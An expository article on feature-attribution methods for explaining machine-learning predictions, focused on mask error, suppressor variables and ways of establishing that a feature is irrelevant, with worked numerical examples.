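# Mask error and related metrics for scoring attributions on irrelevant features

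## What a feature attribution is, and how irrelevant features can test it

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Given one example, such as a patient's record or a photograph, an attribution method assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the output, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Developers use these numbers to debug models, and a doctor might use them to see which region of a retinal scan led a network to its diagnosis. The numbers can be wrong, however, and researchers have not agreed on how to tell. One partial check uses features that have no effect on the output. Any attribution these features receive is error, and mask error is the average of their squared attributions.

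A linear model shows what attributions look like. Take

f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0x₃ + 0x₄

at the input x = (1, 1, 1, 1), where the output is 1. To say how much x₁ contributed, one needs something to compare with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore define an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For images they use a black picture, for text a vector of zeros. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0, 0), moving x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the output, moving x₂ takes away 2, and moving x₃ or x₄ does nothing. The attributions are (3, −2, 0, 0). They sum to 1, which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property known as completeness. A baseline of one half for every feature would give (1.5, −1, 0, 0) instead. The first two numbers have changed and the two zeros have not.

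The user must also choose the target, which is the model output to be explained. The linear model has only one output. A classifier has several, so *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) makes the class an argument of the attribution method, along with the model and the example. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called the logit. A last step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. So do logits of 7 and 5, because an amount added to every logit cancels in the division.

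Attributions also depend on whether one explains the logit or the probability. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) considers a logit equal to x₁ + x₂ that passes through a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of softmax. At x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ receives the whole increase of about 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 100, the probability is again almost 1, but each feature receives only about 0.25. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain the logit because the attribution of x₁ to the probability halves even though its contribution to the logit doubles.

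### The methods in brief

Several common methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the target changes as one feature changes. Input times gradient multiplies that rate by the feature's value. The method is usually credited to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) and implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. A gradient can mislead because it describes the model only at the input itself. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but it is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero there.

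Sundararajan and colleagues propose Integrated Gradients as the remedy. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output. In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to approximate the average within 5%.

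DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) works back from the target through the layers of the network, much as a gradient computation does, but it uses the finite difference between each unit's activation on the input and its activation on the baseline. The contributions add up to the change in the target. For non-linear units, DeepLIFT can use either the Rescale rule, which applies a single ratio to all of a unit's inputs, or the RevealCancel rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately.

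The remaining methods only need to run the model on altered inputs. Feature ablation sets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the target falls. It is simple, but if either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, so both receive zero. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME switches off random subsets of the features, weights the resulting samples by their closeness to the original example, and fits a small linear model to the outputs. The model's coefficients are the attributions.

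Shapley value sampling starts at the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and credits each with the change it brings. It then averages these credits over many random orders. The exact Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average over all n! orders of n features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a regression like LIME's gives the same values if its samples are weighted correctly. This regression is called KernelSHAP. With four features, for example, a sample with one or three of them at their actual values must have twice the weight of a sample with two.

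On the four-feature model with a zero baseline, all of these methods give (3, −2, 0, 0), except that LIME's values shrink somewhat when its fit favours few features.

### Why the methods disagree

The methods can disagree when the function is nonlinear. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a zero baseline. If we add a third feature, x₃ = 2, that the function ignores, the methods give the following attributions.

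| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Feature ablation | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of these results is calculated correctly. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller input, so a small change in x₂ never affects the output and Integrated Gradients credits x₁ alone. The Shapley value averages over both orders in which the inputs can be added. When x₁ is added first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ is added, so x₂ gets the credit for that order. Removing either input brings the output down to 0, so ablation credits each input with the full amount and violates completeness. Although Sundararajan and colleagues were arguing for their own method, they called it "somewhat subjective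 to prefer one result over the other".

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace these differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to take from the reference to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. DeepLIFT can also give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. The differences are large in realistic settings. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both put the features in the same order.

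The attributions for a trained network usually cannot be checked directly, because even a labelled photograph does not come with a correct contribution for each pixel. Researchers have tried indirect tests, but Sundararajan and colleagues found fault with those they considered. One test is to erase the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether the class score drops, but it may drop only because the erased picture is unlike anything in the training data. Another is to draw a box around the object and measure how much attribution falls inside, but a network that recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf under it does use pixels outside the box. In each test, a bad result could come from the altered data, the model or the attribution method, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

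Building the model by hand removes only part of the difficulty. We then know its mechanism exactly, as we do for min(x₁, x₂), but the table still has three different answers for x₁ and x₂, so someone has to pick a rule before those features have a correct attribution.

### The feature that should receive nothing

The function ignores x₃, and every method in the table gives it zero, even though the methods disagree about the other two features. Mask error and related metrics are based on this idea. They measure how much attribution a method gives to irrelevant features, which should receive none, without having to settle what the relevant features should receive.

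The principle comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley set out how to divide a game's winnings among its players, and his axioms imply that a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. Game theorists call this the null player property, and the literature on sharing the cost of joint projects calls the same requirement Dummy. Sundararajan and colleagues took it from that literature, citing Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004), and called it Sensitivity(b). Their version requires that if the function a network computes does not depend mathematically on a variable, the attribution to that variable is always zero.

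Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give an unused feature zero attribution. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a line, and the gradient with respect to an unused feature is zero at every point on it. The Shapley value averages the effect of switching a feature on over all the orders in which features can be switched on, and for an unused feature that effect is always zero. Friedman showed in an earlier working paper that any additive cost-sharing method that satisfies the dummy axiom is a weighted average of methods that follow a path from the zero point to the final one. Integrated Gradients uses one such path and the Shapley value averages over many, but an unused feature gets zero attribution on every path.

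Economists contest the axiom as a rule for dividing money. For example, a postal service that charges the same for rural and urban letters makes some customers pay for costs they did not cause, and many people think that is fair. This objection hardly applies to attributions, because they describe a function rather than divide money.

A more serious exception concerns what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define their values through a conditional expectation, which is the model's average output given the features seen so far. Suppose that in the data x₃ is always an exact copy of x₁, that every feature is 0 or 1 with equal frequency, and that there are no other dependencies. In the four-feature model, learning that x₃ = 1 then reveals that x₁ = 1, and the expected output rises by 1.5. Since each of these two features determines the other, they split the credit, and the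 attributions are (0.75, −1, 0.75, 0). x₃ receives 0.75 even though the model multiplies it by zero. If the values are instead computed as though the features were independent, which Lundberg and Lee suggest as a simplification, the result is (1.5, −1, 0, 0). Gevaert and colleagues distinguish attributions that describe a particular model from attributions that describe how informative the features are in the data. The conditional version leans toward the second kind, so zero is the right attribution for an unused feature under many definitions but not all.

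Although most methods satisfy the axiom by construction, a test can still be useful. LIME has no such guarantee. On a non-linear model, its proximity weights or random sampling can leave a small coefficient on a feature the model doesn't use. KernelSHAP is exact only when it evaluates every combination of features, and with many features it has to sample. Software can also depart from the published method. And a theorem about unused variables is of little help until someone has established that a given feature is unused, or irrelevant in some weaker sense.

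### XAI-Units

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) introduced the term mask error in *XAI-Units*, an open-source benchmark presented at the ACM FAccT conference. They modelled it on software unit tests, small checks that each exercise one behaviour of a program. Seven generators of tabular data are paired with handcrafted networks, and each pair isolates one kind of model behaviour: a plain weighted sum, a feature that cancels another, a feature whose value of zero carries meaning, a weight that depends on a category, an abrupt change in gradient, a Boolean formula, and inputs with no effect on the predicted probabilities. Two image generators paste shapes or dinosaurs onto textured backgrounds, and a text generator inserts a rare word into prompts for a language model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned to answer that word with one fixed token. Where they could define exact attributions, the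 default score is the mean squared difference from those values. They mostly computed the exact values by setting features to a baseline of zero and recording the change in output. On the weighted sum, every method they tried on the handcrafted networks had an error of zero to three decimal places, except the sparse form of LIME, at 0.005. They acknowledge that performance on handcrafted networks may not carry over to real ones, and they also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

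For the inputs with no effect, Lee and colleagues provide a mask instead of exact attributions. The mask is 1 for each standard feature and 0 for each feature that adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Mask error uses only the attributions where the mask is 0, so one can score a method without first deciding what attributions the standard features should have.

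## Establishing that a feature is irrelevant

A zero in a mask marks a feature as irrelevant, but people who build masks mean different things by "irrelevant". Functional irrelevance is a property of the model and means that the feature never changes the target. Statistical irrelevance is a property of the data and means that the feature carries no information about the label given with each example. Annotated irrelevance is a person's judgement that the feature should not matter, as when a radiologist outlines a tumour and treats the rest of the scan as background. Both the model and the data can contradict this judgement.

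The first two have exact definitions. Write x₋ᵢ for all the features except xᵢ. Feature i is functionally irrelevant to a target f if

f(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = f(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ)

for any two values xᵢ and xᵢ′ and every setting of the other features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use this condition to state the Dummy axiom. The condition depends on the target: the features that XAI-Units marks with a 0 meet it for the probabilities but not for the logits. Feature i is statistically irrelevant if it is independent of the label Y, that is, if

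P(Y | Xᵢ = xᵢ) = P(Y)

for every value xᵢ. The second definition mentions no model, and it looks at the feature on its own.

Neither property implies the other. The copied feature x₃ in the earlier four-feature example is functionally irrelevant, yet it predicts the label just as well as x₁. The reverse case, a functionally relevant feature that doesn't predict the label, has caused more problems.

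### A feature that only cancels noise

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example that goes back to a 2014 paper by Haufe and others. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. One sensor records the label plus noise, x₁ = y + n, and a second records the noise alone, x₂ = n. The noise is independent of the label.

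If the noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sign of x₁ gives the right label 84% of the time. The second sensor alone predicts the label no better than chance. Together they always give the right label, because x₁ − x₂ = y + n − n = y. So the best model subtracts x₂ from x₁, even though x₂ is independent of the label. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it suppresses the noise in x₁.

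On this model, input times gradient gives x₁ an attribution of x₁ and x₂ an attribution of −x₂. Here are three examples.

| y | n | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Squared attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In the last row, the sensor that records only noise receives the whole output. If a mask marks x₂ as irrelevant, all of this attribution counts as error. The squared attribution is n², so over many examples the mask error approaches the mean of n². This mean is 1 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and 4 when the standard deviation is 2, although the model's outputs are the same in both cases. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and feature ablation would score no better, because with a zero baseline they all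 give −x₂ on this model.

Although x₂ and y are independent, they become dependent once we know x₁. If x₁ = 1.5, then x₂ = 0.5 means the label is 1, and x₂ = 2.5 means it is −1. This happens because y and x₂ both affect x₁. In causal diagrams, a variable with two incoming arrows is called a collider, and learning its value makes its causes informative about each other.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical version. A patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, against the doctor's instructions. The blood glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. If the reading is 125 and the patient ate no carbohydrates, diabetes explains the reading, since without diabetes the noise would have to be four standard deviations above its mean. If the patient ate 100 units, breakfast fully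 explains the same reading and diabetes becomes very unlikely. Shapley values computed from these conditional probabilities therefore give a large breakfast a negative attribution, which a careless reader could take to mean that it protects against diabetes.

Suppressors can occur in ordinary data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading and therefore gives age a weight. In photographs, a model can use the background to estimate how bright the scene is, which helps it recognise the object. It is less clear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, found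 that many methods assigned importance to suppressors in simulated data, but they thought the size of the effect in real applications was hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields.

### What the common methods give a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out the attributions for a more general case, in which x₁ is the label plus noise and x₂ is a second noise term correlated with the first. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the two noise terms, c their correlation, and k = c·s₁/s₂. The best linear classifier has weight α on x₁ and −αk on x₂, where α = 1/√(1 + k²) only scales the weights. With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor, x₂, has a slightly larger weight in magnitude. If k is above 2, the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature, and any rule that keeps only the top-ranked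 features would keep the suppressor.

| Method | What it gives the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −αk |
| LIME | roughly proportional to −αk |
| Integrated Gradients with baseline value x₂′ | −αk(x₂ − x₂′) |
| Shapley value, other features averaged as if independent | −αk·x₂ |
| Shapley value with conditional expectations | ½α(c²h(x₁) − k·x₂) |
| Loss increase when the weight of x₂ becomes zero | α²c²s₁² |
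| Loss increase when the values of x₂ are in random order | 2α²c²s₁² |
| Pattern, FIRM and M-plots | 0 |

In the fifth row, h(x₁) is the expected noise in x₁ given its observed value. The entry for Integrated Gradients differs from Wilming and colleagues' formula, which contains squared feature values. Their formula does not follow from the method's definition. A linear model has a constant gradient, so the integral is the weight times the feature's change from the baseline. Their conclusion still holds after this correction, except when x₂ equals its baseline.

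The three methods in the last row use the training data as well as the model. Pattern computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. An M-plot shows the average output among examples that share a value of the feature, and FIRM measures how much that average varies across values. Since the model has cancelled the noise, its average output is the same for every value of x₂, so all three methods give x₂ zero.

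Pattern, FIRM and M-plots also give zero importance to some features that help determine the label. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let the label be their product. Knowing either feature alone leaves both labels equally likely, so each feature is statistically irrelevant and all three methods give it zero. But together the two features determine the label completely. This exclusive-or (XOR) problem shows that independence from the label is not enough to show that a feature is useless.

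Martin and Haufe write that looking at features one at a time is not enough to establish that a feature is irrelevant. Their example, the product of two features that are each 0 or 1, doesn't show this, because the product must be 0 whenever x₁ is 0, so x₁ alone is informative. The example works if the values are −1 and +1 instead. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses a wider definition of importance that also includes features related to the label by construction. One of its image problems is an XOR of two block shapes, each of which can be brighter or darker than the background. Any single pixel in a shape is bright equally often in both classes, so the shapes count as relevant only under the wider definition.

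### Whether a suppressor should receive attribution

Haufe and colleagues require an attribution method to give non-zero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property and present it as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

Their argument starts from how people use attributions. A scientist looks for variables related to a disease, and a suppressor would mislead the search. A doctor checks a model against medical knowledge and may reject a good model because an apparently unrelated variable gets a high attribution. A regulator sees that a hiring model puts weight on sex and suspects discrimination, when the weight may remove the influence of sex from another feature. Someone who wants to change a real-world outcome won't achieve that by changing a suppressor. In each case, people take "important"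 to mean "related to the outcome", which is false for suppressors.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, instead treat the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output, regardless of how the real-world quantities they represent affect one another. They determine an input's effect by setting it to a value and leaving the distribution of the other inputs unchanged. On this view, x₂ is relevant in the model x₁ − x₂ because changing it changes the output.

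The two sides sometimes disagree about what it means to change a feature. Haufe and colleagues discuss a variant in which x₁ = y − x₂ and the model computes x₁ + x₂. They say that interventions on x₂ would not affect the output, because the model still recovers y. This is true if x₂ changes in the world, since x₁ then changes with it, but not if someone changes only the number that enters the model. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 while x₁ stays fixed raises the output by 1. Janzing and colleagues avoid the confusion by using separate symbols for a feature of the real object and the input that a program receives.

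Chen and colleagues think the choice between being true to the model and being true to the data depends on the application. They compare interventional Shapley values, which break the dependence between features, with observational ones, which use conditional expectations. They trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index, which was not an input, had an interventional value of zero and a nonzero observational value.

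Two further experiments support their case for keeping both interventional and observational values. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and moved up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This follows almost directly from the definition, because in a linear model the interventional value is the weight times the feature's distance from the average, which is also the effect of moving the feature there. In the second, more informative experiment, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model gave weight to some genes and none to others correlated with them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes because it spread credit over the correlated ones. When they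 used a less sparse model, which itself spread weight over correlated genes, the interventional ranking also did better.

Haufe's group wants suppressors to receive no attribution, but neither kind of Shapley value ensures this. Take the last row of the sensor table, where x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and the output is −1. With conditional expectations, x₂ alone carries no information about the output. But x₁ = 0 leaves both labels equally likely, so adding x₂ afterwards moves the expected output from 0 to −1. Averaged over the two orders, x₂ receives −½. A Shapley value that is true to the data in Chen's sense can therefore still give attribution to a suppressor, and a mask that marks suppressors as irrelevant would penalise both kinds of value.

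The disagreement has continued. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because interventional ones require evaluating the model at combinations of feature values that never occur. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe a related dispute over whether a feature should receive credit when it affects the output only through its association with other features. Some researchers want it to receive credit and others find such credit paradoxical, and Kumar and colleagues see serious problems with both positions.

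Haufe's group has tried to build methods that reject suppressors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the Pattern idea to local explanations of non-linear models. Martin and Haufe instead change the Shapley value. To measure one feature's importance, they set the other features by intervention rather than observing them, which stops a collider from linking its causes. In the breakfast example, carbohydrates then receive no importance for diabetes. This method requires the user to know the causal structure of the data, which generally cannot be inferred from the data alone.

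Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent measurements and the label is their difference. The model is again x₁ − x₂, but now both features are associated with the label, so a statistical mask would mark both as relevant. Integrated Gradients uses only the model, the input and the baseline, so it gives x₂ the same attribution in both settings. That attribution counts as error in the earlier setting but not in this one. Mask error based on a statistical mask can therefore show that a method is unsuited to finding predictive variables, but not that it has misdescribed the model.

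Haufe and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. A test of whether attributions describe a model correctly therefore needs a mask based on functional irrelevance. A statistical mask is appropriate when someone offers a method for finding features related to the label.

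### Masks that establish functional irrelevance

The most direct way to establish that a feature is irrelevant is to set the network's weights by hand. If every path from the feature to the target includes a zero weight, the feature cannot change the target, and anyone can confirm this by reading the weights. Lee and colleagues justify their handcrafted networks by the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's name for how many different models can fit the same data equally well. For instance, when x₂ always equals x₁, one trained network may put a weight of 3 on x₁ and none on x₂, while another may put 1.5 on each. Their predictions are identical on such data, but x₂ is functionally irrelevant only in the first. Knowing the data-generating process is therefore not enough to tell which network training will produce.

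Handcrafted networks are usually small. Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, extend the approach to synthetic convolutional networks and vision transformers for image classification, designed so that the exact contribution of each input pixel is known. They contrast these contributions with the "guessed" ground truths of earlier benchmarks. They find that attribution methods highlight every instance of a concept even when only some contribute to the output. A mask covering every instance would miss this error.

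A second option is to keep a trained network but cut the connection between part of the input and the output. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao et al., 2022) does this in a setting called DiFull. The input is a grid of images, and the score under test is connected to only one of them. Gradients with respect to the other images are zero, and covering those images cannot change the score. So methods that work back through the network and a method that covers one patch at a time all do almost perfectly at the input.

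An extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), found that most methods based on the network's internal activations placed their attributions very poorly. A method that covers random sets of patches also credited disconnected regions, because it had covered them together with connected ones. The disconnected regions could not have influenced the score, so the methods are at fault. However, this guarantee applies to the network after the cut, and a method might behave differently on the intact network.

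One can also look for irrelevant features in an existing model. Khakzar and colleagues (2022) generate null features from the model itself, so that the test fits the network someone wants to explain. The evidence for irrelevance then comes from a search or a measurement rather than a proof from the network's structure. Its strength depends on the range of inputs tested, because a feature that has no effect when combined with one set of other features may have an effect when combined with another.

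For text, Camburu and colleagues (2019) use a two-part network in which a selector chooses some of the words and a predictor receives only those. A word left out cannot affect the prediction directly, but it could do so indirectly by changing which words the selector chooses. Proving that the word is irrelevant therefore also requires showing that the selection stays the same without it. The proof applies only to that sentence, since the same word may well matter in another.

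### Masks that establish statistical irrelevance

Adding random features to the data before training is easy and works with any model. *ChaosMining* (2024) describes a benchmark whose standard tabular setting has 10,000 examples and 100 noise features. Its audio recordings have ten channels, and only the first contains the spoken command that the model must recognise. If random features are independent of the label and all the other features together, they cannot act as suppressors, and the best possible predictor does not need them. Independence from the label alone does not guarantee this.

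A trained model may still use features that are irrelevant to the label. Suppose someone fits a linear regression to 100 examples in which the label has random error with a standard deviation of 1. An added noise feature, also with a standard deviation of 1, will typically get a weight of around 0.1 by chance. Input times gradient correctly reflects that weight, so the mask error on the feature is about 0.01. In the *ChaosMining* experiments, wider networks predicted less accurately, possibly because they had memorised the noise features. If so, part of the attribution on those features correctly reflects the networks' use of them.

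Zhou and colleagues (2022) instead reassign the labels so that only known features predict them. A model that beats chance on new examples must be using those features. But its accuracy is little evidence of whether it also uses other features, especially if they interact with the known ones. The method therefore gives strong evidence for the features marked 1 in the mask but weaker evidence for those marked 0, and mask error depends only on the features marked 0.

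Careful editing can produce similar control in text. For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from plot summaries of well-known books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt", and a language model must identify the grammatical gender. Words such as "heart" appear equally often under every label, so on their own they give no information about the gender. The editing has to be exact, though. In the non-binary version "touches" becomes "touch", so a mask that marked the verb as irrelevant would be wrong.

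Their model, BERT, had been trained on a large body of other text. It may have picked up associations between gender and words that are balanced in the new sentences, so its output may still depend on those words. Attribution on such a word violates the statistical mask but may describe the model correctly. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues use such attributions to look for leftover bias, and they say that agreement with the data is only one possible goal of an explanation.

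Attribution methods can also assign importance to irrelevant features for reasons unrelated to suppression or learned bias. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on data without watermarks, with watermarks that depended on the class, and with watermarks that were pure noise. They concluded that visual prominence at test time influenced the attributions more than anything the models had learned about the watermarks. A high error on the noise watermarks would therefore not by itself show that a model was using them for suppression.

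### Outlines and human judgement

Object outlines are the easiest masks to obtain for images. An outline is exact if a program pasted the object onto a background, and approximate if a person drew it on a photograph. Even an exact outline doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the rest of the picture, and many models learn to use the background. Lee and colleagues, who used pasted shapes and dinosaurs, say only that a good method applied to a well-trained model "might" favour the foreground.

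Even in a synthetic picture, deciding which pixels are relevant takes some thought. In the simplest *XAI-TRIS* problem, a T-shaped block appears near the top left in one class and an L-shaped block near the bottom right in the other. Clark and colleagues mark both places as relevant in every picture, because a model can also identify a T picture from the empty space where an L would be. In some versions they also smooth the background noise, which makes pixels outside the shapes correlate with pixels inside them and turns the outside pixels into suppressors. The marked regions are as accurate as before, but a good model now has a reason to use pixels outside them.

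Clark and colleagues also note that a model may use only some of the relevant pixels and be equally correct. This doesn't make mask error less reliable, but a model's use of pixels where the mask is 0 does.

Experts may also be wrong about the data they annotate. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model can find complex patterns that nobody has noticed, and a specialist who expects the evidence elsewhere may reject a correct explanation. If a scan contains signs of disease outside the tumour, a mask that follows the tumour's edge is wrong about both the model and the data. Annotation can show whether an explanation agrees with an expert, but other evidence is needed to treat disagreement as the method's error.

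### Checking a mask on the model

Whatever the source of a mask, one can test functional irrelevance directly. Choose the target first, since the answer may differ between a logit and a probability. Take an example, replace the value of the supposedly irrelevant feature, keep all the other inputs fixed, and run the model again. Repeat this with many examples and many replacement values, and record the largest change,

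δ = max |f(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) − f(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)|.

Testing a hundred examples with twenty replacements each takes only about two thousand model runs. δ should be the largest change rather than the average signed change, because increases and decreases can cancel in an average. If δ is no bigger than the computer's rounding error, the test provides no evidence against the mask. If δ is clearly larger, the feature is functionally relevant and the zero in the mask is wrong for that target.

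In the sensor example, the output is 1 when x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5. Replacing x₂ with −0.5 raises the output to 2, so one run is enough to reject the mask. The other inputs must stay fixed. If the experimenter had generated new readings from both sensors with the new noise, x₁ would have fallen to 0.5 and the output would have stayed at 1.

A test on a limited sample can miss a feature's effect. Suppose that a model outputs 1 if either x₃ or x₄ is 1, and that both are 1 in every available example. Changing either one to 0 has no effect, but changing both does, so it helps to change all the masked features together as well as one at a time. A test can also miss an effect if it covers too narrow a range of values. A feature that enters the model through ReLU(x − 100) has no effect until it exceeds 100, so testing values up to 90 would show no change.

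The test should include the baseline among the replacement values and set some of the other features to their baselines too, because attribution methods evaluate the model at such mixtures, even when they look nothing like the data. Feature ablation reports the change in output from one replacement, and a Shapley value with a fixed baseline averages several such changes. If the test covers all the mixtures that these methods use, neither attribution can exceed δ in size. With δ = 0.01, a squared attribution above 0.0001 must then come from the approximation or the software. This limit does not hold for Integrated Gradients, because a function can be steep in places and still change very little overall.

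## Computing mask error

Once someone has settled on a mask, computing mask error takes very little arithmetic. Write aₙᵢ for the attribution of feature i on example n, C for the set of features that the mask marks with 0, and |C| for the number of features in that set. For N examples,

mask error = (1 / (N·|C|)) · Σₙ Σ_{i∈C} aₙᵢ².

Squaring keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling. The score is zero only if every irrelevant feature receives exactly zero on every example.

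Suppose a model has five features, of which the last two are irrelevant, and a method gives those two the following attributions on three examples.

| Example | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

The squares add up to 0.15. There are three examples and two irrelevant features, so the mask error is 0.15 / 6 = 0.025.

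The divisor is easy to get wrong. Lee and colleagues define mask error as the "mean squared attribution assigned to the common features". In the dataset's XAI-Units documentation page, *datagenerator.uncertainty_aware*, the developers call it a modified mean squared error for the common features, whose attributions should be 0. Both descriptions imply division by N·|C|. But a programmer could set the relevant features' attributions to zero and call a standard mean squared error function, which would average over all five features and return 0.15 / 15 = 0.01. On a single dataset, this shrinks every method's score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. But it makes scores hard to compare across datasets, because adding relevant features would lower the score even if the irrelevant features' attributions stayed the same.

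One published result suggests that the package divides by N·|C|. Lee and colleagues reported a mask error of 0.991 for DeepLIFT applied to the logits of their ten-feature handcrafted network. For a linear logit with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's attribution for a feature is its weight times its value, and XAI-Units' *datagenerator* lists a normal distribution as the default source of those values. If the values have a standard deviation of 1 and the common features have a weight of 1, the mean square over the common features should be about 1, close to the reported error. With one common feature, dividing by all ten would give about 0.1. However, a larger weight could make up for a larger divisor, so only the code can settle the question.

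### The uncertainty model

Lee and colleagues call the network that they pair with this metric the uncertainty model. XAI-Units' *model.uncertainty_model* describes it as a single linear layer without a bias, followed by softmax. The linear layer computes a logit for each class k,

z_k = Σᵢ w_ki xᵢ,

where w_ki is the weight of feature i for class k. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities,

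p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A standard feature has different weights for different classes. A common feature c has the same weight v for every class, so it adds the same amount, b = v·x_c, to every logit. The new probability of class k is

exp(z_k + b) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + b) = exp(b)·exp(z_k) / (exp(b)·Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = p_k.

The factor exp(b) cancels whatever the values of x_c and the other features, so the common feature is functionally irrelevant to every class probability.

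This is a stricter test than a feature with a weight of zero. The network multiplies the common feature by v, which changes every logit, and only the final softmax cancels the effect. A method that works back through the layers must therefore reproduce this cancellation, whereas one that only compares outputs will measure no change.

The gradient shows the same cancellation. When the logit zⱼ rises, p_k changes at the rate p_k(1 − p_k) if j is k, and at the rate −p_k pⱼ otherwise. Multiplying each rate by the weight of feature c for that class and adding them up gives

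∂p_k/∂x_c = p_k (w_kc − Σⱼ pⱼ w_jc).

The sum on the right is the feature's average weight over the classes, with each class weighted by its probability, so a feature raises the probability of class k only if its weight for that class is above the average. If all the weights equal v, the average is also v, because the probabilities sum to 1, and the gradient is p_k(v − v) = 0.

In this model, equal weights are necessary as well as sufficient for a feature to have no effect on any of the probabilities. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so the gradient can be zero for every class only if each weight equals the average, which means that all the weights are equal.

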